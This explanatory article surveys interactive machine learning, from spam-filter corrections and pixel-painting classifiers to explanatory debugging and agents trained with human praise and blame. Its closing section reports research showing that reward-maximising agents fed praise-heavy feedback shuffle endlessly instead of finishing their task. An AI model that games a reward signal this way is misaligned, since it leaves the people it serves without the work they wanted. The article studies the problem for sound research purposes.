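# Interactive machine learning and companion systems: how people teach and correct AI while it is in use

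## What it means to teach a system while it is in use

Interactive machine learning adjusts an AI system in short cycles. A person sees what the system does, responds, and soon sees the effect. The person is the teacher and the system is the learner, though many people would not think of themselves as teachers, since they only pressed a button or corrected a suggestion. Recommendation services, music software, robots and programming assistants can all learn this way. So can the junk filter in an ordinary mail program, which is simple enough that one can follow how an error leads to changed behaviour.

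### One correction, step by step

Suppose a spam filter puts an email from a new landlord in the junk folder, and the recipient finds it and presses "Not Junk". In the mail program Thunderbird, this moves the email back where it came from and adds it to the examples the filter uses to learn what good mail looks like, according to Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*.

The rest is arithmetic. The programmer Paul Graham, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), set out the simplest filter of this type. For each word, the program compares how often it turns up in junk and in good mail:

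spam probability of a word = share of junk containing it ÷ (share of junk containing it + share of good mail containing it)

Graham's example is "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 junk messages and 3 of 500 good ones, giving it a junk probability of .971. If the landlord's letter mentions cash, the good count rises to 4 in 501 and the probability falls only to .962. The probability changes much more for rarer words. Suppose the letter also contains "deposit", which had previously appeared in six junk messages and no good ones. Graham's filter gives such a word .99, the highest value it allows, and the landlord's letter lowers that to .75.

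To score a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from .5. It multiplies those probabilities together, then divides the product by the sum of itself and the product of the fifteen complements (one minus each probability). A message that scores above .9 goes to junk. A word at .99 multiplies the odds of junk by 99, and a word at .75 multiplies them by 3. A second letter from the landlord that would have scored .99 under the old counts now scores about .75 because of the change in "deposit" alone, so it reaches the inbox.

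A correction is only evidence for the filter to learn from. Mozilla warns that marking a message as junk does not guarantee that the filter will catch the next one like it, and that the filter works poorly unless its owner marks good mail as well as bad. Designers also have to decide which actions count as feedback. In Thunderbird, deleting a message without marking it teaches the filter nothing. In Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002), every message the owner does not delete as spam is treated as good mail, so an owner who deletes junk with the ordinary delete button trains the filter to let more of it through.

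### Rapid, focused and incremental

The mail filter's word probabilities and the rule that combines them are its model, the part of a system that turns an input into an output. Training a model means setting its numbers from data. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defined interactive machine learning by three properties of its model updates. They are rapid (the model changes immediately in response to the user), focused (only a particular aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). Such updates let people who know nothing about machine learning steer a system by trial and error, because they can see what each input did and adjust the next one.

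In ordinary training, specialists collect data, choose which features of the data the model will use, pick an algorithm, tune it, test the result and often repeat the process. The people who will use the system supply data or answer questions, and the specialists decide what to do with the answers. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that one group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings, recomputed the groups and called another meeting. The specialists found this so laborious that they wrote new algorithms that let a biologist try many groupings in one sitting.

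Real systems meet the three properties to different degrees. Graham's filter makes small changes, and almost all of each change falls on the words in the corrected message, but it recounts the mail only at intervals. Tab, a model made by the programming editor company Cursor, fits the definition less well. It suggests what a programmer will type next, handles over 400 million requests a day, and learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor releases new versions frequently throughout the day, whereas it says most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a named model every few months. But a programmer who rejects a bad suggestion is one of a great many users and can't see that rejection take effect, so Tab mostly lacks the trial and error that Amershi and colleagues had in mind.

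They also restricted their article to people who teach on purpose, and set aside systems that adapt to a user's clicks without the user's knowledge. That restriction now looks too narrow. Implicit feedback, meaning a signal read from what users do anyway, is the easiest kind to collect, though it can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a system like Cursor's, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only turned away to answer the phone.

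### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

A filter makes one decision per message, but a robot or software agent takes many actions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. It has to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually shifts towards policies that it estimates will bring more reward over time. Usually an expert writes in advance the function that calculates the reward. In several research projects that Amershi and colleagues review, a user gives the reward instead.

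People cannot score everything an agent does, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score a person would have given. The agent then learns from the predictions.

Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, have adjustable numbers called weights. Fine-tuning means further training a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific body of data. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* defines supervised fine-tuning as training on a curated set of labelled examples for the task.

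The version of the system that produced the data also matters. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version that is now in training. If a teacher corrected last month's version, some of those corrections address mistakes the current version no longer makes, and none address its new mistakes. Cursor gives this as a reason for updating Composer, another of its models, so quickly. A full round from user feedback to a new version takes about five hours, which keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy.

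### Who is in control

Researchers use several overlapping terms for machine learning that involves people. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system controls the process and chooses which examples a person labels, often those it is least certain about. In machine teaching, a human expert in the subject controls the process and decides what the system learns from. Interactive machine learning lies between these, with the person and the system sharing control and interacting more closely.

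The middle category is loose. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024), which adopts the same division, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback in it. In this method, developers train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The method does not easily meet the test of rapid, focused and incremental updates when the people judging are paid labellers who never see the model change.

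Asking who makes each choice works better than labelling the whole application, as Sporring (2026) argues in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of systems that mark out regions in images, such as organs in a medical scan. In such a system, the software may propose which part of the image to look at, the person chooses where to mark an error, and either may move on to the next view. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues similarly describe robots that wait for the human to step in, robots that approach the human with questions, and hybrids that do both.

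*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) takes a more sceptical view, contending that in all these arrangements the AI still controls the decisions and people merely "guide" the model towards a better result. This is true of the mail filter. Its owner supplies the examples, and the filter then decides whether each message is junk. An owner who wants certainty has to give the filter explicit instructions instead of examples. Mozilla recommends a list of trusted senders, whose mail the filter may not mark as junk, or rules written by hand.

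### What a teacher can give

Baraka and colleagues distinguish four common teaching signals (demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking) and treat natural language separately because it can convey several of them. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, uses the example of a warehouse robot learning where to put new stock, which works well for comparing all five. The paper's categories are slightly different, because "evaluating" includes corrections, which most other researchers keep separate from scores.

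| Signal | With the warehouse robot | What the learner gets | What it costs the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher guides the arm and shelves a box | An example of which action to take at each point along the way | The teacher must be able to do the task, and each demonstration covers few situations |
| Correction | The teacher sees an unstable grip and adjusts it | A better action at the point of the error | The teacher must spot the error and know the remedy |
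| Evaluative feedback | The teacher rates the placement good or bad | A score, with no alternative | Little effort, though scores vary with attention and between people |
| Ranking | The teacher puts four possible shelf positions in order | Which options beat which, but not whether any is good | Slow with many options, and hard when they are alike |
| Language | The teacher explains that heavy boxes go at the bottom | An instruction, a judgment or a reason, which may apply to later cases | Easy to give, but the robot must connect the words with what it perceives and does |

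The signals differ in how much they can convey. Cui and colleagues measure this as information gain, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about its own parameters once the teacher has answered:

information gain = H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)]

Here ω stands for the parameters, c for the teacher's choice of answer, H for entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) and E for the average over possible answers. The number of possible answers limits how much uncertainty an answer can remove on average. A single good-or-bad verdict on a whole run has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Giving the same kind of verdict on each of ten segments allows 1,024 combinations, which can carry up to ten bits. Four shelf positions can be ordered in 24 ways, which can carry up to about 4.6 bits.

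These are upper limits, and people often fall short of them. A teacher who has to choose between two equally bad grips cannot express how the robot should hold the object. Baraka and colleagues make the same point about an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to walk. If both gaits on offer are uncomfortable, the wearer struggles to rank them. Scores have a different weakness, which is that they don't show what went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model works out a sum and gets 21. The reward marks the answer wrong but does not show whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake, so the model needs many more attempts to find out. A correction would have shown the mistake after one attempt, but it requires a teacher who can follow the working.

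### Influence in both directions

Baraka and colleagues set four minimal conditions for human-interactive robot learning: at least one robot interacts with at least one human; the robot's performance on some task improves over time because of the interaction; the human's actions or communication influence the robot's behaviour; and the robot's actions or communication influence the human's input. A robot that only runs a ready-made program for detecting people's moods does not qualify, even though it contains a learned model and talks to people. It would qualify if it trained that program during the conversation, using people's responses to its actions.

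The condition about improvement is best read as an aim, since learning from users can also make a system worse. The last condition matters most because it rules out treating the teacher as a fixed source of correct answers. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who was training a system to recognise her bowing gestures. She learned from the recogniser's errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed, so she corrected her own technique as well as the system.

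The influence can also do harm, as in the case of the mail filter. Graham observed that the better a filter gets, the more likely its users are to ignore everything it catches. They stop looking in the junk folder, so they miss the rare good message that lands there, and the filter never receives the correction that would have prevented the next such error.

### Where the correction goes

A companion system is a technical system that adapts to one user through a stored description of that person's abilities, preferences and situation. In *An Introduction to Companion-Technology*, Biundo and Wendemuth call this description the user model, and their examples of possible companion systems range from ticket machines and cars to fitness apps.

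Such a system keeps what it learns in a written record, and updates an entry if the user's behaviour departs from the recorded expertise or preferences over many episodes. The mail filter instead keeps corrections as training examples, so an owner who pressed the wrong button can move the message to the other pile, and the next recount removes the mistake. A correction used to train a reward model changes the model's prediction of what people like, and behaviour changes only after the policy has trained against that prediction. RLinf's guide skips the reward model and uses each acceptance or rejection directly as the reward. The correction is then spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, and there is no simple way to find and remove it.

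Teaching a system can change its weights only temporarily, or have a lasting effect without changing them. Sporring describes one image-marking system that adjusts its network just for the image on the screen, and another that leaves its weights alone but keeps finished images as context for later ones. Where a change is stored also influences whom it affects. An entry in one person's record alters the system for that person, while new weights in a shared model affect everyone who uses it, including people who would have corrected it the other way.

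## Correcting a classifier with labels and with reasons

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as the mail filter sorts junk from good mail. The filter's owner has to wait for a mistake to turn up before correcting it. Crayons, a tool from Brigham Young University, let people look for mistakes and see the effect of each correction within seconds.

### Paint, view, correct

Fails and Olsen (2003), in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, wanted designers who knew nothing about image processing to be able to make programs that respond to a camera, for example by following a hand. Such a program needs a classifier that decides which pixels are hand. With Crayons, making one goes like this:

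1. The user loads some photographs and creates two "crayons", Skin and Background.
2. The user paints a few strokes with each. The painted pixels become labelled examples, and the rest of the picture stays unlabelled.
3. Crayons trains a classifier on the strokes, applies it to every pixel and lays the result over the photograph as a see-through colour.
4. The user looks for places with the wrong colour, paints over them with the right crayon and retrains.

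In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier mistakes too much of the hand for background. The user paints over more of the skin, and the second classifier finds most of the hand but also mistakes some of the background for skin. After one more round of painting, the classifier is good enough to use.

The loop only works if step 3 is quick. Fails and Olsen set a limit of one to three seconds. This was demanding in 2003, because a user can easily paint 200,000 pixels and Crayons described each one by about 175 features (its colour values, and sums of those values over blocks of neighbouring pixels). Most of the algorithms they considered were too slow. Neural networks and boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, took far too long to train. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each pixel the label of the most similar example, trains easily but has to search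 all the examples for every new pixel. That made it too slow to use, because the finished classifier had to label a whole image in a quarter of a second.

They chose decision trees. A decision tree finds the feature and threshold that best separate skin from background, splits the examples there, and repeats the process on each part. It never uses features that don't help, so the designer does not have to select any. An exact search for thresholds was still too slow, so Crayons searched only the middle fifth of each feature's values. The trees learned somewhat less well, but Fails and Olsen accepted this because the user could correct mistakes quickly.

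Five people with brief training then built four classifiers each, stopping when 98% of pixels matched a careful hand labelling. The laser spot classifier took 39 seconds on average and the skin classifier took 5 minutes 20 seconds. People who painted a little and retrained often finished sooner than people who painted a lot between rounds. With only five users, and accuracy measured on the same pictures they painted on, the test is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on new pictures. Fails and Olsen say that hand-written classifiers take days to months, but they base this on their experience and not on a control group.

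Their other paper on Crayons, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), complicates the case for speed. It compared two training algorithms, and Sporring reports the timings for ten users building a skin classifier. They needed three to four minutes with the algorithm that generalised better, and more than ten with the one that trained faster. The gap is large, but the paper gives no statistical tests, and ten users alone are too few to support my reading.

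A likely explanation is that once retraining takes only a few seconds, better predictions save the user more time than faster ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* therefore recommends a classifier that both trains quickly and generalises well.

### The same loop today

ilastik brings the Crayons loop to biologists and doctors. A user paints sparse strokes on a microscope image, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) labels the remaining pixels. In *A semi-automated imaging and analysis pipeline for NET quantification*, a study of immune cells, the researchers picked five to nine representative images for each cell type and marked some pixels as cell or background. They then switched on ilastik's Live Update function and went on adding strokes until the cells stood out correctly. ilastik also offers other ways of working, such as classifying whole objects. Delcourt,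 Trouilhet and colleagues (2024), in *The Human in Interactive Machine Learning*, count seven, and judge that users have to invest heavily to master them.

Segmentation means marking out an object in an image, and the outlined area is called a mask. Newer segmentation tools start from a large pretrained network, so a single click often gives a good mask. Further clicks improve the mask, but in many tools they don't train the network. For example, SAM2, a leading model for video, stores a user's corrections as context while its weights stay fixed, so the same error can come back a few frames later.

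Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation*, made SAM2 learn from a user's corrections. They attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original network unchanged. When the user corrects a frame, the adapter trains on that correction for about half a second. At the next error, the system first offers the adapter's mask, and the user either accepts it or makes another correction, which trains the adapter further. The adapter starts afresh with each new video. In one clip of playing cards coming apart, this method cut the number of corrections from 14 to 5 and the estimated time from 5.6 minutes to 3.2. Across several difficult video datasets, it cut corrections by 18–34%.

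Most of that evidence comes from simulated users. A program compared each mask with the right answer, clicked on the centre of the error up to three times, and supplied the full correct mask if the clicks were not enough. Real people's clicks are less helpful. Sporring describes RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 real clicks and built a simulator from them. The users it simulated needed roughly 5–29% more clicks than conventional simulated users to reach the same quality.

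*BrainIAC* (2026), a system for outlining brain lesions, learns from a user's corrections and applies what it learns to later patients' scans. Once the user has finished correcting a mask, the network takes one training step towards producing that mask without any corrections. The system then compares the network's new attempt with the finished mask, places new clicks on the remaining errors, and trains the network to respond to them. It does not reuse the user's own clicks, because they could produce weak or trivial updates. The method treats the finished mask as correct, so if the user overlooks a lesion, the network is trained to overlook it too.

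### What a correction is worth

Sporring uses a small example to separate the information in a correction from its benefit. The example has two images of two pixels each, and every pixel is either object or background. If all 16 possible labellings are equally likely, a label on any unlabelled pixel halves the number that remain possible and so supplies one bit of information.

Now suppose the user has already labelled the first pixel, and the model gives a probability of 7/8 that the second is object, when it is really background. It gives 1/2 for each of the other two. One can score the error at a pixel as −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the true label. This is 3 bits for the second pixel and 1 bit for each of the last two. A label on any of the three supplies one bit of information, but a label on the second removes three times as much error. Pointing out a confident mistake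 helps most, provided that the update works. Sporring writes the general relation, for this kind of error, as

expected improvement = information about the labels to be predicted + excess error before the update − excess error after it

where excess error is how much worse the model does than the best possible use of the same corrections. A clumsy update can therefore waste a good correction, or make things worse by spoiling predictions elsewhere.

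An unmarked pixel is harder to interpret. The user may have checked it and agreed, missed an error, or left it for later. If users mark 10% of the places they see, the model could be wrong at 10% of them with users catching every error, or wrong at 20% with users catching half. The marks alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so Sporring suggests having someone independently check a random sample of the unmarked places.

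Counting marks is also a poor way to measure effort. In one annotation study that Sporring reviews, people took about four seconds to decide that a mask needed no clicks. Later rounds took longer, which fits the idea that small errors are harder to find. Timing people directly gives better evidence, though the studies are small. One physician outlined 933 hearts in scans with RootPainter3D, which trained on the corrections throughout. The last ten hearts took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, but this comparison leaves out the earlier hearts, which took longer. In a fairer comparison using the related tool RootPainter, two annotators spent equal time on corrections and on ordinary full labelling, and the resulting models did not differ significantly.

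### Letting the system choose the question

Crayons left users to decide where to paint. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a Brigham Young thesis, points out that it gave them no guidance about which pixels to label or when to stop, and tries seven active learning techniques in it. The best-known technique of this kind is uncertainty sampling, in which the system asks about the item whose label it is least sure of. One common measure is entropy:

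uncertainty of item x = −Σ q(y | x) log₂ q(y | x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability the model gives label y, and the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels, a 50–50 prediction scores 1 bit, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.47, and a certain one scores 0.

Suppose a grower has 1,024 apples in order of weight, and a buyer rejects every apple below some weight that the system does not know. The system first asks about the middle apple, because it is least certain about that one. If the buyer accepts it, all the heavier apples are acceptable too, so the system next asks about the middle of the lighter half. Each answer halves the range, so the system finds the cut-off after about ten labels. If the buyer labelled apples at random instead, ten labels would leave about 170 possible cut-offs on average. Finding the exact one would take about 680 labels, because the buyer would have to label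 both the apple just above the cut-off and the one just below it.

In real data, entropy is high for pixels on blurred edges, where experts would disagree and another label would resolve little. BALD avoids choosing such pixels by comparing many candidate models. It takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. If every candidate gives each of two labels a 50% probability, the score is 0, because the answer would not favor any candidate over the others. If half the candidates are sure of one label and half are sure of the other, the score is 1 bit.

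Uncertainty sampling has had mixed results in practice. Sporring reports that in XpertLoop, a system for outlining kidneys and tumours, choosing cases by entropy alone sometimes did worse than choosing them at random. Another system, CEREALS, also took into account how many clicks each region of a street scene would take to label. It reached 95% of the accuracy of full labelling with 17% of the clicks, whereas entropy alone needed 34%. Those labels came from an existing data set, so no one had to answer the system's questions, which people can find annoying.

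### Right answers for the wrong reasons

More labels do not always fix a classifier, even when the system chooses well which examples to have labelled. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that tells huskies from wolves. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow, so it learns to use snow as a sign of a wolf and classifies a husky in snow as a wolf. The user can supply the label "husky", but that one picture is outnumbered by the pictures of wolves in snow, and the label does not show that the background was the problem.

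If every wolf in the collection stood in snow and no husky did, labels would not help correct the classifier, because a rule about snow and a rule about the animal would agree on every picture. Ordinary testing would not reveal the model's reliance on snow if the test pictures came from the same collection, and uncertainty sampling would not select these pictures because the model is confident about them. Teso and colleagues give watermarks as another example of a false clue, and mention that similar faults have affected models for diagnosing COVID-19.

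A person who can see what a model relied on can often say what is wrong with it. In 2007, Simone Stumpf and colleagues had a program predict which folders emails from a public Enron collection belonged in. They showed people the predictions and the program's reasons, and let them reply however they liked. According to Teso and colleagues, the participants easily gave plenty of feedback. They proposed features the program had not used and said that some words should count for more or less, which they could not have conveyed just by choosing the right folder.

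### Training on a corrected reason

Explanatory interactive learning lets the user correct the system's reason as well as its answer. The system picks an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input mattered most, perhaps by colouring the important pixels. The user supplies the right label and can also mark parts that should not have mattered, such as the snow in the husky picture.

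Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, turns that mark into new training examples. It makes several copies of the photograph, replaces the snow in each with random values, and labels them all "husky". The model then retrains on the enlarged collection. The snow now varies while the label stays the same, so a rule about snow no longer fits these examples. The method needs no change to the training algorithm and works with almost any classifier. According to Teso and colleagues, it has fixed faults in simple text classifiers and reduced the labelling needed, but it requires storing the extra examples.

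The other main approach changes what training tries to minimise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced it in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Leaving out a routine penalty on large weights, their loss is

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. In the second part, Aₙ_d is 1 if the user marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would shift if that input changed slightly. λ sets the weight of the penalty for relying on marked inputs.

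In a simple two-class model (logistic regression), the derivative equals w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight on the input and p is the probability of "wolf". If snow has a weight of 2 and the probability of "wolf" is 0.9, the penalty is (2 × −0.8)² = 2.56, before multiplying by λ. Cutting the weight to 0.5 at the same probability would reduce the penalty to 0.16. Training therefore shifts weight from snow to other features that still give the right label.

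Ross and colleagues tested this on small images designed so that two rules each predicted every label. One rule used the colours of the four corner pixels, and the other used three pixels in the top row. When they penalised reliance on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. They also added grey squares to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit during training but was random in the test. A network trained with the penalty did well in the test, while an ordinary one did badly. In both experiments the researchers knew exactly what to mark, but a user looking at real data may not.

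Teso and colleagues report that a later version of the penalty worked on a real scientific problem, stopping deep networks from using false clues in images of plants. There are now many variants, including one that rewards a model for using the inputs that a person marked as relevant. In a 2022 comparison, none was best on every measure.

### Adjusting the model by hand

In explanatory debugging, the user changes the model directly. Todd Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts messages by topic. Like Graham's spam filter, its classifier combines evidence from individual words. The screen shows which words led to a prediction and how much each one counted. The user can add or remove words and change how much each one counts. The person with the new landlord could have made "deposit" count less, without waiting for the filter to adjust its counts.

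In a 2015 study, 77 people trained a classifier to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Some used EluciDebug, which showed the classifier's reasons and let people edit them. The others used a version without explanations that learned only from labels. The EluciDebug group understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is good evidence for combining the two features, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing the reasons from the effect of editing them, because the comparison group could do neither. The task was also easy for this approach, since most people can name words associated with hockey.

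Kulesza and colleagues also proposed principles for such systems. Explanations should be faithful and complete without overwhelming the user, changes should be easy to undo, and the system should always act on feedback and show what effect it had. Teso and colleagues point out that these principles conflict with each other and that no general method satisfies them all. For example, a complete explanation of a large neural network would overwhelm any user.

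### Misleading explanations and extra work

A user who corrects a model's reasons relies on the explanation being accurate, but it is often only an approximation. LIME, the method used in the original CAIPI, makes random variations of the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Because the variations are random, the resulting explanation can be imprecise. Even an accurate explanation of one prediction may be of little help in understanding the next.

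The "right for the right reasons" penalty can also miss a model's reliance on a false clue. The formula w(1 − 2p) gives zero when p is 0.5, however large the weight on snow. A photograph on which the model is undecided therefore adds no penalty, even if snow pulled the model away from the right answer. The most direct check is to test the corrected model on pictures in which the false clue is absent or appears with the other class.

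Researchers have tried to make the explanations more reliable. Some methods produce explanations that are guaranteed to be faithful to the model, but Teso and colleagues found that nobody had yet used them in this kind of teaching. Others summarise the whole model as a set of rules that the user can edit, such as "approve the loan if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". Covering rarer cases takes more rules, which makes the summary harder to read. For text, a system called FIND shows each feature that a network has learned as a cloud of typical words, and the user can switch off features that are irrelevant to the task.

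Reading and marking explanations also takes more work than choosing a label. Teso and colleagues reply that a few explanations can often replace many labels, and that users need only correct the faults they see. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on made an average error of 2.52 per selection in the final test, compared with 2.87 for those who received none and 3.05 for those who received empty explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice session, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

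A better display can also help people find faults without taking more time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested people's ability to find the faulty step in a language model's reasoning. They succeeded 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with ordinary written reasoning, with no significant difference in speed. Both 2025 experiments measured what people understood or did, and neither retrained a model on their answers. Yang and colleagues did train on text corrections when they extended their live adapter from video to a classifier that distinguishes similar kinds of image, and it brought consistent improvements there too.

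## Training an agent with praise and blame

Someone watching a program play Tetris may not know where the next piece should go, but can usually tell a good placement from a bad one. Evaluative feedback suits such tasks because the teacher only has to judge what happened, not supply the right answer as someone labeling an email does. Two keys on a keyboard are enough to give this feedback. Learning from it is harder than giving it, because people use the keys in ways that ordinary reinforcement learning does not allow for.

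### Predicting the teacher's verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent learns to predict what feedback its trainer would give for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. One cycle goes like this:

1. The trainer presses a key for good or bad, which the program reads as a number, h.
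2. The program compares h with the feedback it had predicted for the last action, and moves its prediction part of the way towards h.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action open to it now, and takes the best.

In Knox and Stone's experiments the prediction was a weighted sum, w · x, where x is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w holds the weights. The update is

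new w = w + step size × (h − w · x) × x

If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. The agent needs no separate mechanism for trying new actions, because blame lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent tries that one next. This method fails if the best action is one the trainer has never thought of.

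Feedback also arrives late. A Tetris program places less than one piece a second, so a key press plainly refers to the last placement. Knox and Stone's other task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. Here the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than anyone can react. They therefore assumed a probability distribution f over the trainer's delay, and gave each recent action a share of the credit:

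credit for an action = ∫ f(t) dt, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

For Mountain Car, TAMER treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from an action to the trainer's feedback as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The action before it covers a quarter of the 0.2-to-0.6-second range and gets 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that get 0.375 each. TAMER combines the descriptions of those three actions in these proportions and makes one update.

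Human trainers gave agents a fast start but not the best final play. Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. An earlier program that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Most Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Programs that searched through whole policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents outperformed a well-tuned self-taught agent for about five attempts before it caught up.

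### Deep TAMER and the bowling game

A weighted sum works when a programmer has chosen useful features, such as the state of the Tetris board, but it fails on raw video. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent's input is two successive screen images, or 51,200 numbers.

No trainer can give enough feedback to train a large network from scratch. Warnell and colleagues first trained a network to compress game screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from them, which requires no human judgment. The trainer's feedback was then used to train only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input. They also stored all the feedback and trained on it repeatedly. The trainer gave a signal about once every 25 steps, while the program made an extra update from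 the stored feedback every 10 steps.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. Each gave around 1,000 feedback signals per session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine people finished with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in nine more sessions, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods in the same time.

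The result shows that people can train an agent to perform better than they can themselves, as long as they can judge its performance. This would be hard to achieve with a learner that only copies demonstrations. However, the result comes from a single game, bowling, and two rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill at it. The agents' scores also fluctuated considerably during training.

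The assumed feedback delay also mattered. Bowling trainers tended to wait two to four seconds after the throw to see how many pins fell. A distribution that allowed delays of up to four seconds gave better results than one Knox and Stone had suggested, which concentrates on the first second or so. The right window therefore depends on whether people judge the action or its outcome, which a designer has to find out for each task.

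### What people mean by praise

TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback, whereas the older approach was to give that feedback to an ordinary reinforcement learner as reward, like points in a game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people's feedback can be treated this way. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They dragged the mouse up for positive feedback and down for negative, and could attach the feedback to an object such as a bowl. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action.

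All but one of the participants succeeded, but they did not behave as Q-learning assumes. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive. Most people already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing the task badly, so her improvement does not explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that blame seemed useless to people because a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to it immediately.

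People also used praise to give directions. Fifteen of the eighteen participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it, so the praise could only mean that she should pick it up next, but Q-learning credited the praise to her last action.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew three changes from this work: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that shows the teacher what the agent is about to do or is unsure of, and a visible response to errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports a second user study in which the agent learned significantly better on several measures once people could guide it as well as judge it. Giving people a proper way to say "use this next" is probably easier than persuading them to stop using the praise button for that purpose.

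### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

Excess praise has a stranger effect on any agent that looks ahead. Such an agent adds up the rewards it expects, multiplying each by a discount factor once for every step until the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, while with 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its value.

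Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door five steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the session ends at the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot can expect:

walking to the door: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

stepping forward and back forever: (1 − 0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

The robot earns more by shuffling back and forth forever than by reaching the door, even though the trainer blamed every backward step. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 doesn't change this. When the robot is one step from the door, finishing is worth 1, while turning back and continuing to shuffle is worth about 2.1. With these numbers, the robot prefers to finish only if the discount factor is below about 0.82. An agent that considers only the next signal, as TAMER does, compares +1 for a forward step with −0.5 for a backward one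 and walks straight to the door.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed that real trainers often create this trap. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Among them were eight whose Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game. Knox and Stone then took the feedback models learned from nineteen Mountain Car trainers and had a reinforcement learner maximise the predicted praise. All nineteen models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and eighteen did with a discount factor of 0.99.

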